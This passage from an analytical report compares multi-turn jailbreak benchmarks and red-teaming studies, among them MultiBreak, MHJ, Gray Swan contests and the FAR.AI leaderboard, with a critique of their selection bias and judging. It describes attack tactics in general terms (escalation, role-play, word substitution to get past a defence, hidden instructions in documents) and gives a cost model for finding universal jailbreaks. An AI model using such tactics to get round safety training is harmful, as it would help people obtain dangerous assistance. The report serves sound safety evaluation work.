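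The appendix to *MultiBreak* also sorts the scripts into seven attack types. If we apply the same formula to these types, with log 7 in place of log 26, the score is about 0.51. Two types, gradual escalation and role-play (or invented scenes), account for 91% of the scripts, while logical tricks account for 27 scripts. MultiBreak is therefore very diverse in the attacker's requests but much less so in the attacker's methods.

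The pipeline also changed the mix of topics. High-risk advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and technical guidance, grew from 8.2% of the original requests to 24.8% of the final scripts, while fraud shrank from 20.2% to 8.7%. Advice rose from seventh place to first and fraud fell from first to joint fifth, although Song and colleagues say the order of the categories stayed broadly the same. They attribute the changes to some categories being harder to jailbreak and to models suppressing others less strongly, which is plausible. As a result, about a quarter of the benchmark concerns advice that many chatbots will give with a warning. Failing on those scripts is probably less serious than failing on the ones about weapons, which make up 7.5%.

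An even spread of topics helps a researcher find weak spots, but it may not be realistic, since real attackers presumably care about some topics much more than others. A representative sample of their conversations could well have a low diversity score.

### Attack success compared with the older datasets

Song and colleagues tested five models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini. They report ASR@*N*, the share of scripts that succeed at least once in *N* tries. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard, a small model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The table gives the means over the five models, calculated from the paper's results.

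| Dataset | ASR@1, Llama Guard | ASR@10, Llama Guard | ASR@1, GPT-4o-mini | ASR@10, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 6.9% | 18.5% | 42.8% | 66.7% |
| MHJ | 40.4% | 66.1% | 42.1% | 64.6% |
| SafeDialBench | 11.7% | 29.4% | 46.6% | 77.6% |
| Red Queen | 12.3% | 42.5% | 23.6% | 57.5% |
| MultiBreak | 75.0% | 92.7% | 57.5% | 88.3% |

MultiBreak has the highest mean in every column, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. At one try, it is 35 percentage points ahead of the next dataset with Llama Guard as the judge and 11 points ahead with GPT-4o-mini. The abstract reports leads of 54.0 points on the DeepSeek model and 34.6 on GPT-4.1-mini, both measured with Llama Guard. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they are 3.1 and 10.3 points.

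Extra tries also close some of the gaps. At ten tries, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Red Queen is about level with MultiBreak on GPT-4.1-mini (93.0% against 93.2%) and slightly ahead on Gemini (89.0% against 88.5%). If GPT-4o-mini's judgments are right, an attacker who makes ten tries would do about as well on those two models with Red Queen's old templates as with MultiBreak's scripts.

### Selection by success

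MultiBreak's high ASR is partly built in, because a new script entered the dataset only after it had succeeded. Other models will probably fail on these scripts too, partly because the attacks are strong and partly because the models were trained in similar ways to those the scripts had already beaten. We can't tell from the ASR alone how much each reason contributes.

For MultiBreak, the answer depends on how much the models and judges used to choose the scripts overlap with those used to test them. The judges were the same for both, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini. If Llama Guard wrongly marks a certain kind of harmless reply as harmful, scripts that produce such replies are more likely to enter the dataset, and Llama Guard will count them as successes again in the test. When people checked a sample, Song and colleagues found that Llama Guard had flagged many harmless replies from two of the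 models.

The test models partly overlap with the models in the selection loop. The appendix lists four open models in the loop, from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, although a diagram in the paper shows five. Among the test models, Llama 3.1 8B may have been in the loop, Qwen3-8B is from the same family as a model in the loop, and the DeepSeek model is a modified Qwen. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were not in the loop.

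An experiment in the appendix shows roughly how much selection matters. Song and colleagues used the trained generators to write new scripts for 50 requests unlike those in the pool, apparently without filtering the results by success. With scripts of two to six turns, the ASR@1 was 16.8% on the DeepSeek model, 14.8% on Qwen3 and 20.8% on Llama 3.1. On the finished benchmark, the figures are 26.6%, 48.0% and 63.0%, using the judge that gave the lower figure for each model. The unfamiliar requests may have been harder, and 50 is a small number, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but it probably had a considerable effect.

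The paper's comparison with other attack methods has the same problem. On GPT-4.1-mini, MultiBreak's scripts had an ASR@1 of 71.0%, while two methods that devise a new conversation for each request reached 49.9% and 38.0%. Those methods had one untested attempt per request, whereas MultiBreak's scripts had already passed screening by several models. A fair comparison would have used the first script MultiBreak's generators wrote for each request, whether or not it worked.

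Choosing attacks that work is a reasonable way to build a hard test. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) does this openly, with a small set of "development models" that help generate and select the prompts. Naming these models allows their scores to be kept separate from those of other models. For MultiBreak, the ASR is the chance that an attack which beat several models will beat another one. It would be a mistake to treat the ASR on any selected dataset as the chance that an attack of this kind succeeds in general.

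### Transfer to closed models

Song and colleagues answer this objection well by pointing out that the scripts also work on closed models that were not in the loop. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 80.4% succeed on GPT-4.1-mini and 69.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at the first try. With Llama Guard as the judge, the figures are 74.8% and 67.7%. If the scripts only exploited peculiarities of a few small open models, they should have done much worse.

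However, the two closed models are not entirely independent of the pipeline. GPT-4o-mini was a judge in the loop, and older OpenAI and Google models helped filter the conversations that trained the generators, although the paper says data generation relied "exclusively on open-source models". The successors to these OpenAI and Google models may have inherited some of their weaknesses.

An additional test gives a better check on the judges because it used two that played no part in building the dataset, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Across five target models and these two judges, MultiBreak had the highest ASR@1 in six of ten cases, and an older dataset led in the other four. On the two closed models, MultiBreak was ahead with Qwen3Guard as judge but behind with gpt-oss-safeguard, by 2.0 points on Gemini and 1.1 on GPT-4.1-mini. So there is good evidence that MultiBreak's scripts work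 on closed models, but much weaker evidence that they work better there than the older datasets do.

The test on GPT-5 used 880 new scripts, which Song and colleagues produced in three rounds by running a smaller version of the pipeline with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as the only target. With Llama Guard as the judge, these scripts had an ASR@1 of 32.4% on GPT-5, compared with 8.7% for MHJ, the best of the older datasets. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate was 54.9%, only 3 points above CoSafe. This is modest evidence of transfer, since gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 are both OpenAI models and may share weaknesses. It is stronger evidence that researchers can renew the benchmark by running the generators against a newer model to get several hundred new attacks, which they can't do with a fixed collection of templates.

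The dataset's size also helps in testing defences. One existing defence reduced the ASR@1 on GPT-4.1-mini from 71.0% to 19.4%, but the effect varied between topics. Attacks about breaking into computer systems were among the most successful without a defence and among the least successful with either of the two defences tested, while high-risk advice remained a problem. A developer could act on these differences, which would be difficult to establish with 20 conversations per topic.

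### Uniqueness and coherence in Automating Deception

Large datasets need automatic quality checks because nobody can carefully read thousands of conversations. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) ran such checks on the 1,500 attack scenarios they published in *Automating Deception*. They report that 98.4% of the scenarios are unique and 96.2% have a coherent, escalating structure.

GPT-5 supplied the topics, 1,000 on illegal activities and 500 on offensive views. Each topic went into one of two fixed five-turn templates. Both templates rely on the foot-in-the-door effect, the tendency of people who have agreed to a small request to agree to a larger one. In the template for offensive views, three of the five turns have no blanks to fill in, so they are identical in all 500 conversations.

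"Unique" here means only that a conversation is not an exact copy of another, so changing a single topic word is enough to qualify. Kumarappan and Mujoo also report a very low average similarity between conversations, 0.036, but they measured it with TF-IDF, which gives little weight to words that appear in most of the documents. The score therefore mostly reflects the topics and hardly counts the templates' shared wording, which a reader would notice at once.

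The coherence figure, 96.2%, is the share of conversations that become steadily more complex from turn to turn. On average, the last message is 5.73 times as long as the first. This growth is built into the two templates, so checking it in 1,500 copies adds very little. It is also unclear how complexity was measured. A third of the dataset would fail a measure based on length, because the second message in the template for offensive views is shorter than the first.

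The number of scenarios can also make the results look more certain than they are. GPT-4o Mini's ASR on the illegal activities was 33.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30.6% to 36.5%. The interval is narrow because there were 1,000 topics, but they all used the same template, and a different one might have given a very different figure. Kumarappan and Mujoo tried several framings beforehand and kept the most effective, so this dataset was also built by selecting for success. Averaged over the two kinds of content, the ASR ranged from 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 65% for GPT-4o Mini. Gemini's result shows that it resists these two templates, but not that it resists gradual persuasion in general.

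MultiBreak's coherence check has a similar weakness. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate how naturally the conversations flow, partly to show that their scripts improve on stitched-together templates like Red Queen's. But Red Queen scored higher with both target models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, Red Queen scored 0.995 out of 1 and MultiBreak 0.947. With Llama 3.1, the scores were 0.784 and 0.706. MultiBreak did better on a second measure, the similarity in meaning between neighbouring messages.

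All of these checks compare a dataset with itself or with other datasets. A conversation can be unique, coherent and faithful to its base request without resembling anything a real attacker would write. *MultiBreak* describes its uneven mix of topics as reflecting real-world conditions, but it bases this on a comparison with the pool of requests that Song and colleagues had collected themselves. Testing the claim would require records of real attacks. The *SafeDialBench* team acknowledges this gap and plans to add attacks from real users.

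## The case for attacks written by people

Without such records, researchers can pay people to attack a model and keep what they write. The main argument for this is that people find attacks that generators miss. A generator learns from earlier attacks and mostly produces similar ones, which may be why two attack types account for 91% of MultiBreak's scripts. A person who meets an unfamiliar defence can test it, work out what triggers it and try something that no dataset contains. But people are slow, expensive and hard to compare fairly with a program.

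### Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

Li, Han and colleagues published the founding study, which introduced MHJ, in August 2024. Most of them worked at Scale AI, a company that tests language models and supplies data for training them. Several new defences had brought the success rate of automated attacks close to zero, but those attacks used a single message. The team wanted to know whether the defences would also stop experienced people in an ordinary chat window.

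Nearly all the red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. They were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six of them worked on each defence.

A red teamer took one of 240 requests from HarmBench and had up to 30 minutes to get the model to answer it. They could send as many messages as they liked and choose between three temperature settings, which control how random the replies are. They could not see inside the model or write its side of the conversation. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second made a new attempt without seeing the earlier one. A reviewer then checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried and a second reviewer checked the result. A final check using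 GPT-4o removed another 6% to 12% of the approved conversations, depending on the defence.

All four defences protected versions of Llama 3, usually the small 8B model. RR and CYGNET interrupt the model's internal processing when it moves towards harmful content. LAT trains the model against disturbances to that processing, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The table gives the ASR per base request. In the combined column, a request counts as a success if any of six automated attacks got the model to answer it. The last column is calculated as explained below.

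| Defence | Human red teamers | Six automated attacks combined | Best automated attack | One red teamer, estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 22% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 37% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 51% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 33% |

The study's best-known claim, that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with single-digit rates under automated attack, is true only of LAT and CYGNET. People succeeded against RR 51.7% of the time, and even the weakest automated attack on DERTA succeeded 16.2% of the time. The zero success rates for automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt, and Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human rate. LAT is therefore the only defence that supports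 the claim without this caveat, although the gap between human and automated attacks on RR is also very large.

The study also warns that automated results may poorly predict how a defence will do against people. The evidence for this is weaker, at least for rankings. RR ranks first, LAT second and DERTA last under both human and automated attacks. The order changes only with CYGNET, whose automated rates came from a different source.

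### Other explanations for the gap

The human attacks had several advantages besides being written by people. One was that up to three people could try each request. If three equally skilled red teamers had tried every request independently, each succeeding with probability *q*, the ASR would be 1 − (1 − *q*)^3. Solving for *q* gives 37% for LAT and 22% for RR. The true rates for one person are probably higher, because the second and third people tried only some of the requests and would often have failed on the same difficult ones as the first. So extra attackers can't explain the gap on RR or LAT. On DERTA, however, the estimate of 51% is below the combined automated rate, so extra attackers might explain the human lead there.

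Time is harder to rule out. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and the red teamers could send any number of messages within the half hour. Their comments show that they could also return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue from there, which let them retry without penalty. In a second experiment, they attacked a model whose developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. They beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points on 43 questions, but the researchers had dropped the 30-minute limit because it was too short. The experiment ended after 240 hours of red teaming, or more than five hours per question.

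The human and automated attacks also differed in number of turns. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, while every automated attack had only one. Li, Han and colleagues suggest a future experiment that restricts people to a single turn, which would separate the effect of human authorship from the effect of conversation. Other researchers have since approached the same question by condensing MHJ conversations into single prompts.

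The judging probably doesn't explain the gap, because it was stricter for human attacks. For automated attacks, GPT-4o flagged harmful replies and one person confirmed them. A human attack counted as a success only if the red teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o all approved it.

The better evidence that people find new ways to attack comes from a survey in the paper's appendix. RR tended to produce gibberish when certain words came up in a reply. Several red teamers noticed this and avoided it by using other terms for the same things. Another had relied on one trick against CYGNET, found that it hardly ever worked on LAT, and discovered a different one that worked. None of these methods came from a list of known attacks. But each person attacked the same defence with many requests and could apply lessons from one to the next. An automated attacker with the same opportunity to learn might also have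 improved.

A larger dataset favors automated attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, a practice platform from the security company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated anything, and they were presumably more skilled than average, so their skill may explain part of the gap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons for caution with such comparisons: open contests mix experts with beginners, and a program can make far more attempts than a person.

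These findings are compatible. MHJ is good evidence that people with half an hour could find vulnerabilities that the automated attacks of 2024 had missed. It does not show that people do better per attempt or per dollar, and it explicitly does not claim that human red teaming is superior. The Crucible analysis recommends that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out, which seems sensible.

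### An Italian dataset that keeps its failures

MHJ contains only successful attacks, but *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) also includes failed ones. In that study, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model for Italian and English developed by a group at the same university. The students produced 1,364 adversarial dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three attacker messages in each. Only 185 of the dialogues (13.6%) succeeded.

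The dataset is smaller than its number of dialogues suggests, because the researchers counted branches of conversations, and branches can share their opening turns. Students averaged about four minutes per branch, while Scale's professionals had half an hour. Some of the nine tasks don't involve harmful help, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word or break arbitrary rules that the researchers had added to its instructions. Attacks on the arbitrary rules succeeded 48% of the time, which raised the overall success rate.

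Giarrusso and colleagues labelled every dialogue by hand using a three-level taxonomy of techniques. Its top level has seven families, defined by how the attack is meant to work. A dialogue can belong to several families.

| Family | What the attacker does | Dialogues | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | fills the conversation with false or gradually worse material | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | assigns a role or sets up an invented scene | 696 | 15.1% |
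| Persuasion | uses arguments, emotion, authority or pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | buries the request in a complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | sets the model's instructions against its safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | pretends to have special authority over the model | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding | disguises the text of the request | 139 | 9.4% |

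("Data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data. Here it refers to the conversation, and it includes most of what an earlier section called context-building.)

Plain requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time, so the techniques seemed to help. The differences between the families are too small to support a ranking, especially because students chose which technique to use on which task. Ready-made trigger phrases that computers had found in earlier research had the highest success rate, 23.5%. This weakens the case for human attacks slightly, but the rate is based on 12 successes in 51 dialogues, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%.

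The team then tested whether GPT-5 could recognise jailbreak attempts from the user's messages in 91 successful dialogues, leaving out the tasks about hidden words and instructions. It recognised 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when the taxonomy was added to its prompt. With the taxonomy, it recognised 13 dialogues it had previously missed and missed two it had previously recognised, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But every dialogue in the test was an attack, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The long list of jailbreak techniques may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. Testing it on harmless conversations as well would have shown whether this was the case.

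GPT-5 did much worse at naming the techniques. It found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it, and did slightly worse on the finer levels. The categories overlap and the human labels may be debatable, but these scores are low enough to suggest caution about attack-type labels in any dataset so large that a model has to assign them. MHJ partly avoids this problem because each red teamer chose the main tactic from a list and explained in a note what they had tried.

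### From public contests to private benchmarks

Gray Swan, the company that offered access to CYGNET, recruits attackers through public contests. Since opening its Arena in September 2024, it has run 19 challenges in which people attack anonymous models for prize money. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan's Andy Zou made the same complaint about fixed benchmarks as Anthropic and proposed the contests as a remedy. NIST, the US standards agency, also sees contests as a way to learn what determined attackers can do against models that resist known attacks.

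The contest of spring 2025 shows how submissions become benchmark items. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, and attackers tried to make them break a stated rule. Automated judges assessed attempts quickly, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American AI safety institutes. Gray Swan then rechecked the successful attempts with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each combination of scenario and model. This left 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840. Gray Swan can replay them against any new model, and it planned to keep the leaderboard private and refresh it through later contests.

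The quota of five is a good idea because without it, the collection would consist mostly of attacks on weak models, which are the easiest to break. Attacks that beat robust models also tend to work on weaker ones, but NIST found in its analysis of contest data that attacks on weaker models are much less likely to work on robust ones. When attacks were replayed, a single attack worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough in nearly every scenario for most models. These rates have the same selection bias as MultiBreak's, although the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest.

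Most of this concerns agents, and hidden instructions in documents or web pages did far better than chat. Attacks through chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and hidden ones in 27.1%. For chat jailbreaks, the more relevant source is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched on 1 December 2026, going by the report of Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Two of its 17 benchmarks use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The score is the chance of a break within one attempt:

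| Model | Released or tested | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This also lets it test the most dangerous subjects, which a public dataset has to leave out. But outsiders can't check the attacks or the judging, and Gray Swan does paid work for some of the companies it ranks.

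These figures are far below the 52% to 88% in MHJ, but they are per attempt, while MHJ's rate is per base request, after up to three people had each spent up to half an hour on it. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once on the chemical test against GPT-6.2 Astra about half the time, though clustering of successes probably makes the real figure lower. MHJ also tested research defences on small models, while the tracker covers companies' main products.

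Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that clever red teamers in 2024 could usually break even the strongest models within about a day. In the contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in 12 days, and only 1,179 of those people broke any model. The break rate per message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost of jailbreaking a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. So the best models have become much harder to jailbreak since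 MHJ, though some large developers' models were still cheap to break in July.

Falling break rates in contests have a second possible cause. As Kahn reports, attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to make them. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If such people stop competing, a model could look safer without having changed. FAR.AI's test is useful partly because it doesn't depend on who enters a contest.

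### Limits of commissioned attacks

The most serious problem with MHJ as a dataset is that Li, Han and colleagues left out the failed attacks and all the models' replies. Without the failed attacks, nobody can work out how often a tactic succeeds. If most of the successes use one tactic, it may be because the tactic works or because attackers tried it most often. Without the replies, a reader sees the attacker change course but not why. When a researcher replays the messages to a new model, they are a fixed script, like SafeDialBench's.

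The public dataset also leaves out some subjects. The rates in the paper imply 685 successful attacks on the HarmBench requests, but the dataset has 537 conversations, including some from the biology experiment, so at least 148 successes are missing. Some may have had only one turn, but the team also removed material on biological, chemical and computer security for legal and safety reasons. Cybercrime, chemistry and biology made up 94 of the 240 requests. The published conversations are probably milder than the red teamers' full set of successful attacks. According to the dataset page by Li, Han and colleagues, they are available only on application and for non-commercial research.

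Instructions and prizes also shape what people write. One Scale red teamer named a technique that had worked well against DERTA, and presumed that was why they were no longer allowed to use it. Whatever the reason, the dataset contains less of that technique than unrestricted attackers would have used. In the 2025 contest, Gray Swan paid for the number and speed of breaks as well as for being first. Paying for quantity rewards reusing whatever works, and the analysis found clusters of nearly identical attacks that covered many scenarios and models. One template worked on 58% of the scenarios tested with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because members can win money by repeating attacks, the Arena's crowd of 23,000 may be less varied than its size suggests, although Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* promotes them as people who think differently from any internal team.

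Human attacks become outdated and are expensive to replace. The substitute words that got past RR were a response to its tendency to produce gibberish, and there is no reason to expect them to help against a model without that tendency. Outdated attacks may partly explain why Llama Guard counted so few of MHJ's conversations as successes on GPT-5. Based on the paper's average times, the 685 successes took about 170 hours of red teaming, not counting failures and reviews. CoSafe's machine-written dialogues cost 29 cents each.

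Finally, paid testers have different goals and constraints from criminals. Scale's red teamers had to get through 240 varied requests, whereas a real attacker is likely to want a few particular things and can spend weeks on them. A tester finishes when the reply satisfies a reviewer, but a criminal needs instructions that work, may have the expertise to tell whether they do, and can give up on the chatbot and look elsewhere. Testers also have permission, so they can be much more blatant without worrying about losing an account or attracting the police. Li, Han and colleagues describe their set-up as an approximation of likely misuse, which is reasonable in that the testers used a chat window and had no inside access. Checking whether the conversations themselves resemble misuse takes records of what real attackers typed.

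## The case for attackers that respond to the defence

The red teamers who worked around RR's tendency to produce gibberish were adapting their attack to the defence. This is the normal way to test a system in computer security. Engineers assume the attacker knows the design, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, and trust a system only if such an attacker still can't break it. Attacks written before a defence existed, like EMRA's templates, can't test it this way.

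The word "adaptive" causes some confusion because it can mean that an attacker responds to the model's replies or that it studies how the defence works and designs an attack for it. A language model told to keep rephrasing a request is adaptive only in the first sense, since it treats every defence alike. A person who studies a defence and then writes a fixed script to beat it is adaptive only in the second. The argument from computer security concerns the second sense, but most automated benchmarks use attackers that are adaptive only in the first.

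### Lessons from adversarial examples

The argument reached machine learning through research on adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Attackers usually find them by following the gradient, a calculation of how each pixel affects the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven worked largely by making the gradient useless. Standard attacks failed against them, but the classifiers still made mistakes, and an attacker who knew about the trick could estimate the gradient another way. Attacks adapted to the defences broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

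The other two held up better. One trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and the classifier still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict the developers' claims about this defence. So adaptive testing can separate good defences from bad ones.

They also list signs that an attack is too weak to be informative. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so a failure points to a faulty attack. Multi-turn benchmarks could borrow this idea by testing the attacker on a model without safety training. If it rarely succeeds even there, its failures against a defended model are very weak evidence that the defence works.

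Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that developers tested almost no new defences adaptively in 2017 but nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, although almost all had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. A common fault in these tests was reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones in the original papers, so the developers had probably not searched very hard for them. An adaptive test by a defence's own developers is therefore fairly weak evidence that the defence works.

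*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that language-model researchers then forgot the lesson and went back to testing defences with fixed collections of old jailbreaks. The paper re-evaluates 12 language-model defences, including one of the baselines in the EMRA comparison. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for the majority. The set-ups differed between defences, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

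The comparison with images has limits. According to the same paper, algorithms that need little computation beat people at attacking image classifiers, but expert people were still beating algorithms at attacking language models in 2025. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" now looks doubtful. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published image defences by themselves. *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents working without human help had devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposed such automated research as the minimum bar for testing a defence. If agents keep improving at this, a shortage of skilled attackers will be a weak reason to skip adaptive testing.

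### Simulated users in Robust Critics

A cheaper approach is to have a language model play the user. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, describe how to do this with existing datasets, which mostly contain single prompts. They wanted to test their own defence. In this defence, a model writes several guesses about what the user wants, and a small trained scorer, the critic, helps choose one to guide the reply.

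Each episode starts with a prompt from an existing collection, which determines whether the prompt is labelled adversarial or benign. A second language model receives the prompt as a goal, not as a message to send. In an adversarial episode, it opens with vague questions and works towards the goal, reading the conversation so far before it writes each message. Judges check every reply from the target model. The episode ends when the target model gives harmful help or when an innocent user gets what they asked for.

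The defence success rate is the share of adversarial episodes in which the model neither produces harmful content nor tries to help the attacker. The goal completion rate is the share of benign episodes in which the user gets a correct and safe answer. Some benign users ask questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The table shows results for CARES-18k, a set of medical questions, and WildJailbreak, a general collection.

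| Defence | Medical: attacks resisted | Medical: innocent users helped | General: attacks resisted | General: innocent users helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New defence | 62.5% | 95.0% | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| CAT | 65.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| TPO | 14.0% | 95.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 2.0% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, no added defence | 5.0% | 90.0% | 45.0% | 99.0% |

SmoothLLM resisted 56% of the general attacks, not far behind TPO, but it helped only one innocent user in five, so much of its apparent safety may be unhelpfulness. CAT narrowly beat the new defence on medical attacks but failed to help four times as many innocent patients.

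In the medical episodes, the innocent users get nearly the same instructions as the attackers, including one to hold back the real question until the conversation has built up to it. This usefully stops a defence from treating a slow approach as proof of bad intent, but it makes the innocent users less realistic, since most people with a harmless question presumably just ask it.

Belaire and colleagues also plot a survival rate, the share of conversations in which the model has not yet given harmful help by each turn. In the invented ten-conversation test at the start of this report, survival would be 100% after the first turn, then 90%, 70% and 60%. The curve shows the result for any turn limit, while a single ASR shows it only for the limit the researchers chose.

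This test is incomplete by the standards of computer security, though, because the simulated attacker is given the replies but no information about the defence. Someone who knew that the defence works by guessing intentions would concentrate on seeming well-meaning. The critic also appears to have been trained with the same kind of simulated user that later tested it, so the attacker's style was familiar even though the test prompts were new. Llama Guard helped to judge harm in both stages. The 31% to 38% of attacks that succeeded are therefore better evidence than those that failed, because an attacker better suited to this defence could only succeed more often.

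### Fixed and responsive attacks on the same models

*aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of model safety, tested the same models against a set of fixed attacks called Jailbroken and against PAIR, a responsive method in which a language model revises its attack over repeated attempts. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is safer.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Responsive attacker |
|---|---|---|
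| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20.0 |

Claude-4.5 and Grok 4.1 score less than half a point apart on the fixed attacks, so they look equally safe. Against PAIR, which responds to the defence, they are 58 points apart. Some of that gap may come from PAIR getting several attempts at each request. The scores also appear to rest on only about 100 requests, but sampling error can't explain a difference this large.

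### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

Even with a good responsive attacker, the success rate doesn't measure how much effort the attacks took. Suppose two models each give harmful help in 5% of attempts. Every attack on the first model works 5% of the time, while one in 20 attacks on the second always works and the rest never do. An attacker needs about 20 tries for each new request to the first model, but can find a working attack on the second after about 20 candidates and then reuse it for every request.

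FAR.AI's leaderboard, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), measures the cost of finding such a reusable attack. It excludes all attacks that adjust to the target model's replies, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Every attack is a fixed message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. The simulated attacker adapts only by dropping attacks that fail and keeping those that work.

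Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. The team wrote up 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. To save money, they tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on 54 of the full 72, or 75%. They call an attack that passes all three rounds a universal jailbreak.

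| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These average costs are the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, so the report also estimates the cost of searching until the first success:

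cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts needed to check each candidate × candidates checked before one works × a correction for near-duplicates.

This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and continues to 103 only if at least half succeed. A sample of 103 is enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence. On this measure, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak.

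The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting in the report, but the ranking of domains is less reliable. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains by the second measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also overstates one result by describing the $58 attack as working "across every domain we tested". The technical report counts any attack that is universal in at least one domain, and it found no universal attack for Grok 4.5 in biology.

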